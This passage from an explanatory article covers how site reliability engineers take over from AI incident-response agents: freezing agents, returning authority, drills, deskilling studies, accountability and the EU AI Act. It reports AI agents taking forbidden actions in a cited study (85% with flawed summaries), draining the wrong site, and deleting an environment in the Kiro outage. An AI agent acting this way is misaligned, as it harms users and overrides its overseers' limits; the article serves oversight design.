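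*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) also recommends telling the person which trigger caused the handover. Ordinary software can supply much of the other information they need. In conference slides, Papapanagiotou (2025) of Amazon sets a 30-second target for assembling a card that lists the service, its owner, the last release and recent configuration changes. As in an approval request, the list of the agent's changes should come from a source other than the agent, here the gateway's log.

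Any prohibited action needs to be stated exactly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied what happens when one AI agent finds a reason not to act and another receives only a summary. The summary often mentioned the problem but no longer presented it as a reason to stop. For example, such a summary might read "The storage team is copying data at site 2." Agents working from a set of summaries with this flaw chose the forbidden action 85% of the time. When the researchers restored four facts (that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can confirm it and what to do meanwhile), the agents never chose it. When they left out the explicit instruction to stop, the agents chose it 7% of the time.

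Both experiments tested AI systems as the successors, so they show what information a record can lose, but they don't measure how much time an engineer would save. An engineer should also check the agent's diagnosis before relying on it, because it has just led to a failed repair.

### One commander and a freeze

As soon as a person takes over, everyone needs to know who is in charge. One named engineer, the incident commander, should decide which changes go ahead, whether a colleague or an agent proposes them. Otherwise two people can make repairs that are sensible on their own but conflict with each other, such as two simultaneous traffic drains.

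An agent's fluent messages can obscure that nobody has taken charge of an incident. *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026), a blog post, recommends requiring a short-lived credential to claim an incident. The paging system sends the credential to the on-call engineer's phone, so an agent can post a summary in the incident channel but can't mark the incident as owned. If nobody claims it within five minutes, the page goes to a second engineer.

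The commander's first decision is whether to stop the agents. Google's "Red Button" offers three controls, each of which can create a new problem:

| Control | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts agents' actions already in progress | A half-finished upgrade leaves two versions running that may not work together |
| Block | Prevents new actions by agents | Minor faults that agents normally repair accumulate |
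| Revoke L3 | Makes agents ask for approval everywhere | Requests queue for engineers who are busy with the incident |

These controls address Hochstein's fear of people fighting their own agents, but only if someone realises an agent is acting and every agent goes through the gateway. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't discuss what else stops working when an SRE uses the controls. Suppose agents across a company repair 12 minor faults an hour, and each would take an engineer 15 minutes. Blocking all agents would create enough work to occupy three engineers until the freeze ends. If only one of those faults belongs to the failing service, blocking agents there alone would create 15 minutes of work an hour. A commander should therefore freeze agents on the affected service and its dependencies first, and across the whole fleet only if the harm is spreading or nobody knows which agent is causing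 it.

The engineer also needs to decide whether to finish or reverse a paused action, so the control software should show how far the action has got and offer both options. Agents should keep their read-only access, because the engineer may need their help to search logs.

Controllers keep running after the agents are frozen. If an agent has raised an autoscaler's minimum to 80 copies, the autoscaler will replace any copies that the engineer removes. A deployer may also continue a release that the agent started. The commander needs the list of actors and their recent changes, and may have to pause some controllers separately. Pausing all of them is rarely wise, since an autoscaler may be the only thing keeping up with the morning's traffic.

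The freeze has to work during an outage, when engineers' tools may also fail, as some did at AWS in October 2025. If the freeze depends on the same login system or database as the failed service, engineers may be unable to use it. A second way to freeze the automation, such as revoking the gateway's credentials from a separate network, avoids this.

### Returning authority

When the service recovers, the commander shouldn't simply switch everything back on. During the freeze, agents may have queued repairs based on measurements that are now an hour old. Software should discard these repairs and let the agents start again from current data. If hundreds of agents restart together, they may send a burst of queries and requests to a system that has just recovered.

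A safer order is to reverse any temporary changes, confirm that the service has met its SLO for about an hour, and then let agents act with approval. The commander can return agents in unaffected services to L3 soon afterwards, one group at a time. The agent that made the failed repairs should stay demoted under the team's usual rules. The commander should record each permission that remains suspended and who will review it, because agents are usually the first to respond to minor faults and can't do so if a freeze is forgotten.

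### Practising the takeover

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. By contrast, Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when the work no longer scales, and want SREs to design limits for agents instead.

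Google still hands the incidents that AI Operator doesn't solve to people, and reserves its Red Button for "catastrophic, complex outages". Someone has to diagnose those outages and know what a freeze will stop. Engineers can practise these tasks without taking back all the routine work, and they may not need to remember the exact command for a drain if a tool can supply it.

A useful drill begins partway through an incident. The organiser creates a fault in a test system, lets an agent make one wrong repair, and pages an engineer who doesn't know the cause. The engineer has to claim the incident, read the record, freeze the right agents, find the fault and return authority afterwards. Later drills can leave an error in the record or make the usual freeze control unavailable. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies rather than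 a fixed response to each failure. Scoring engineers only on whether they follow the written procedure would undermine that training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, argues that variation in how people work is an asset as well as a source of error.

The team should record how long each engineer takes to acknowledge the page, explain the problem correctly and end the harm. After 20 drills, the slowest one or two times are a rough guide to a slow takeover in a real incident, though people expecting a drill may respond faster than people woken by a page at 3 a.m. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to understand the problem instead of the 14 assumed earlier, there is no time left for the agent's five minutes, and the team should page a person as soon as a serious alert fires.

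## What site reliability engineers do when agents respond first

Drills, gateway rules and test incidents all take engineers' time, and most of that time has to come from the hours agents save them on incidents.

### A week on call, before and after

Suppose an on-call engineer works 40 hours a week and used to handle ten incidents a week, each taking an hour. An agent now resolves eight of them. The other two take three hours each because they are unfamiliar. The invented figures below show how the engineer might spend the rest of the week.

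| Task | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and ending incidents | 10 | 6 |
| Writing incident reviews and following them up | 5 | 3 |
| Tickets and other manual work | 4 | 1 |
| Reviewing designs of new systems | 1 | 5 |
| Writing and testing limits for agents | 0 | 6 |
| Grading 50 of the agents' decisions | 0 | 5 |
| Maintaining test incidents | 0 | 3 |
| Practising takeovers | 0 | 2 |
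| Other software development | 20 | 9 |

The agent resolves 80% of the incidents, but the engineer's time on incidents falls by only 40%. Reviewing designs and supervising agents take 20 more hours, nine of which come from the work in the first three rows and 11 from software development. Some of the new work is also development, since an engineer who writes a gateway rule is automating a decision. Grading is closer to the manual work that Google caps at half of an SRE's time, because the amount of grading grows as agents do more work.

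The balance also depends on the number of incidents. If AI-written code quadruples the number of changes and incidents triple as a result, the agent would leave the engineer about six incidents a week. Those would take 18 hours, nearly twice as long as all ten incidents took before.

Part of maintaining test incidents is correcting records. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe software that uses people's chat messages, notes and commands to reconstruct how they handled an incident. Google uses these records to train and test its agents, so if a record omits a restart, the wrong action could appear to have worked. Engineers can also comment on each step of AI Operator's investigation and redirect it.

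Engineers may also learn of unfamiliar failures from a new source, tools that analyze user complaints. Google's Detectr groups complaints from social media, support tickets and forums to find outages that ordinary monitoring misses. Someone still has to investigate a report such as "videos stop after ten seconds" when every graph looks normal.

### What teams report and what they predict

In Google's podcast interview *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, the head of its SRE teams describes a move from "human-centric work to human-supervised work". He encourages teams to use agents widely for investigation, which doesn't change production. For mitigation, he wants a person involved for now, and Google limits what agents may do. This sounds more cautious than the whitepaper, in which AI Operator already acts alone in minor incidents. Both accounts could be true if AI Operator handles only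 a small share of incidents alone, but neither gives that share.

Zelesko also describes a change in routine work. When Google replaced one kind of "prober", a program that sends test requests to a service, every team used to change its own code. Now a central team can supply instructions that let an agent make the change for each team.

His other statements are predictions. He expects SREs to be on call much less and to need broader knowledge of more systems. He also imagines agents that constantly check specifications for risks, which people now do mostly by hand. Such checks could be valuable because SREs often join a project after others have settled its design.

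Malik reports that at Microsoft, fewer network incidents need human attention and engineers spend more time on new kinds of failure and on improving the system. He doesn't say how many hours have shifted.

Surveys of the wider industry show less progress. Catchpoint, which sells monitoring software, asks engineers each year how much time they spend on toil, meaning repetitive manual work. Its *SRE Report* (2026) describes a gradual fall between 2020 and 2024, then a rise in 2025. In IT Brew's *AI is adding to, not lifting, burden for SRE professionals* (2025), Catchpoint's chief executive, Mehdi Daoudi, blames stretched resources and a rush to adopt AI that leaves more to fix afterwards.

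Median toil in the 2026 survey was 34% of working time, according to ITOps Times. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026*, 49% of respondents say that AI has reduced their toil. The rest include people who noticed no change and some whose toil increased. These are personal estimates, and a question about AI in general doesn't separate an agent that handles incidents from a chatbot that helps write scripts. More than half of respondents planned to put AI agents into production within the next 12 months, so many of them probably had little experience of agents that respond first.

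### Which manual skills are worth keeping

Papapanagiotou and colleagues would rather have SREs design limits than preserve manual skills that don't scale. The strongest reason is that an hour spent on a good rule improves every restart by every agent, even when nobody is awake, whereas practising restarts for an hour helps only the engineer who does it.

The podcast's host, Matt Siegler, worries that an agent will one day hand a failing system to someone who has no idea what to do. Zelesko replies that engineers should still understand production, though at a more general level than today, and that AI can teach them how their systems fit together. Such teaching would help an engineer who has forgotten which services depend on a database. But if the agent has misunderstood the fault, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake.

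Google's agents also depend on skilled people. AI Operator uses examples of how experts investigated past incidents to guide its reasoning. If engineers stop investigating common incidents, there will be fewer new examples and the old ones will become less useful as the services change. Malik points out that written playbooks preserve senior engineers' knowledge after they leave. Playbooks help less with a fault that none of those engineers saw.

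Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a manual skill. A tool can replace an engineer's memory for commands more easily than their judgement about whether the errors at site 3 come from the site or from a shared database. The engineer needs that judgement to decide whether to approve a drain and to take over after a bad one.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) supports this distinction. Stephen Casner and three colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. The researchers hadn't tested the same pilots earlier, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost.

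Two studies in medicine examined how doctors' skills change over time when they work with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps in the bowel. Once the software was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether it was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used such software, while they used it and after it was removed.

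| Doctors | Examinations without AI | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Poland) | On days without AI, while they used it on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Norway) | After the software's removal | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (Norway) | After the software's removal | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth. The Polish study counted adenomas, which can become cancerous, and the Norwegian one counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

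The six-percentage-point fall in the Polish study has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points and remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the study didn't assign doctors to AI at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or other changes in the patients could explain the result.

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

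Even a temporary loss of skill would matter to an SRE, because an engineer who takes over from an agent doesn't have weeks to recover it first. The Polish doctors were in the same position when they occasionally worked without the AI they routinely used. SREs could lose more skill than the doctors, who still performed every examination themselves, because an SRE may never look at an incident that an agent has resolved.

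### Drills, days without agents and rotation

The table compares three remedies for a team of eight engineers with 28 incidents a week, of which agents normally resolve 95%.

| Remedy | Practice for each engineer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A two-hour drill every month | 12 prepared incidents a year, including rare ones | 16 hours of the team's time a month, plus preparation |
| One day a week without agents | About 26 real incidents a year, most of them routine | Slower recovery on that day |
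| A move to another service every year | Broader knowledge, but few incidents | Several weeks of slower work after each move |

Many teams would struggle to find time for drills. Most respondents to the 2026 survey spend only three or four hours a month learning new skills, according to APMdigest's *SRE Report 2026*, and just 6% have protected time for it. A monthly drill would take at least half of those hours. Only 17% of organisations regularly create failures in production to see how their systems respond. Teams that do so tolerate planned failures better, but Catchpoint's *SRE Report 2026* does not establish whether the practice or the tolerance came first.

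A day without agents replaces work instead of adding to it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions are suitable. If an agent would have saved ten minutes on each of the day's four incidents, users suffer 40 more minutes of harm a week. The team can reduce this by excluding severe incidents and letting the agent step in if the engineer hasn't stopped the harm after ten minutes. The agent can also investigate silently while the engineer works, which gives the team an up-to-date comparison of the two.

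Rotation is easier when services share tools. Zelesko says that Google's common platforms for releases, monitoring and incident response already let an SRE who supports YouTube move to Workspace, Google's office software. But if each of the eight engineers works at half speed for six weeks after a yearly move, the team loses 24 weeks of work a year, about half of one engineer's working year. The engineers also get little practice if agents handle most incidents at the new service too.

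A team with little spare time should probably start with days when engineers handle minor incidents without agents. It will still need a few drills a year, because engineers won't learn from routine incidents what to do when two sites fail together.

### How juniors learn and how large teams need to be

A newcomer to that team would work on 100 incidents in about seven months without agents. If agents resolved 95% of incidents, that would take 11 years, and the newcomer would have only the hardest cases to learn from.

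Working with AI may not make up for this. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjusting for differences between patients, the last rate was almost no higher than the first. The software improved their results, but they did not clearly learn to do better without it. Some of them performed few examinations in the last phase, though, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

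Test incidents can give junior engineers some of the missing experience. A junior investigates a past incident with the data that was available at the time, commits to an action, and only then sees the verified answer and the agent's attempt. Two a week would be about 100 a year. A senior engineer might need an hour a week to discuss them, but a bad takeover could do far more harm than losing that hour. Juniors can also respond first on days without agents. They should start grading the agent on their own later, because someone who has never diagnosed a memory leak will find it hard to tell a correct diagnosis from one that is plausible but wrong.

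Staffing needs don't fall in proportion to the number of incidents, because someone must be available at 3 a.m. even if incidents are rare. Google often splits an SRE team between two distant locations to provide round-the-clock cover. Zelesko hopes that less on-call work will let Google organise teams differently.

A company can reduce on-call staffing by having one engineer cover several services. Three services with separate on-call engineers need 504 hours of cover a week, but only 168 if they share one engineer at a time. That engineer has to be able to take over any of the three services and will probably understand each of them less well. If the engineer takes ten minutes longer to understand an incident, the company has to weigh the harm done in those ten minutes against the staff hours saved.

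Neither Zelesko nor Malik says whether his company employs fewer SREs than before. Zelesko's remark about SREs "automating ourselves into jobs" is a manager's expectation, not hiring data. Engineers still spend 34% of their time on toil, which suggests that the manual work hasn't gone away yet at most companies.

### Who answers for an agent's action

When an agent drains the wrong site, the engineer on call may be the only person named on the incident. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. An engineer fits that description if they wake up after the drain and somebody else wrote the agent's limits.

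Papapanagiotou and colleagues want a complete record of every agent's actions that nobody can alter. This establishes which agent acted, but a company also needs to know which people allowed it to. Malik calls for clear ownership of agents' decisions without describing how to assign it, and he acknowledges that technical mechanisms alone don't settle accountability in critical infrastructure. For a drain that an agent carries out alone, a team could divide responsibility as follows:

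| Decision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Letting the agent drain sites without approval | The engineer who approved its promotion |
| Setting the capacity limit at 80% | The owner of the gateway's rules |
| Giving the agent access to this service | The owner of the service |
| Providing enough people to take over | The manager of the SRE team |
| Acting on the page | The engineer on call |

Each entry should name a person rather than a team, and the name should change when that person leaves. Answering for a decision means explaining and correcting it, which doesn't have to involve punishment. Google's incident reviews avoid blaming individuals, partly because people who fear blame are less likely to report what happened.

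A review should also go beyond "user error", the cause Amazon gave for the Kiro outage. If reviewers stop there, the remedy is to tell one engineer to be more careful. They should ask why the engineer's role included permission to delete the environment, who last checked that role, why the agent deleted the environment instead of making a smaller repair, and why recovery took 13 hours. A good test of the resulting changes is whether they would prevent the same harm with an equally careless engineer on duty.

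### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. One category in Annex III covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, which can include cloud services, data centres and DNS services. At first sight, this category might seem to include autoscalers and operations agents.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the category much more narrowly. An EU country must have designated the operator as a critical entity, and the AI system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to prevent injury or physical damage. Systems that only improve performance, efficiency or cost don't qualify.

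The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples from the draft, includes AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre. It excludes AI that handles trouble tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load. The draft doesn't mention autoscalers or operations agents, but on this reading the category also excludes autoscalers that predict traffic and agents that restart programs or drain sites. An autoscaler with a fixed formula probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because the Act's definition isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

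An agent that controls a data centre's cooling or fire protection could qualify as high-risk if a failure might cause a fire. Requiring a person's approval wouldn't change that, because the European Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't either, because the draft treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

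The draft's definition would probably exclude an AI agent that caused an outage like the one at AWS in October 2025, which disrupted services for more than fourteen hours but put no building at risk. But Recital 55, which explains the category, mentions disruption to social and economic life as well as danger to life and health. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, still requires cloud providers to report significant incidents.

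If an agent did count as high-risk, two articles would matter most to an SRE team. Article 14 concerns design. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 concerns the organisation using the system, which must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
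- monitor the system and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform workers before using the system in their workplace.

A control like Google's Red Button would help a team meet Article 14. A team whose engineers have no protected time for training might find Article 26 harder to meet.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026, partly because technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the underlying obligations haven't changed.

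According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service by the new date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing an agent's language model might count as a significant change. The classification guidelines could also change. The Commission published them in draft in May 2026 and, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, accepted comments until 23 July.

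### How a manager can tell that supervision is real

A company can have named owners, complete logs and a stop control without anyone really supervising its agents. A manager can look for evidence that engineers' work changes what the agents do:

| What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Limits or tools that engineers changed because of something they found while grading | No changes in three months, despite thousands of actions |
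| Time from finding an agent's mistake to preventing it | The same mistake keeps returning |
| Engineers who have ended an incident or drill without an agent in the past three months | Too few to cover the on-call rota |
| Hours spent on grading and practice, compared with the plan | Busy weeks always use up these hours first |
| Agents and rules with a current, named owner | The owner has left or doesn't know about the role |

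Engineers can satisfy some of these measures without supervising any better, for instance by making trivial changes to a rule every month. The manager should also pick ten of the past month's agent actions at random and ask the responsible engineers about each one. The engineers should be able to find out within a few minutes which rule allowed the action, what evidence the agent had, whether the repair lasted and how to reverse it.

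Engineers who can normally explain 90% of actions have only a 7% chance of failing to explain three or more out of ten. Three failures are therefore a good reason to give the engineers more time for supervision or the agents less authority.
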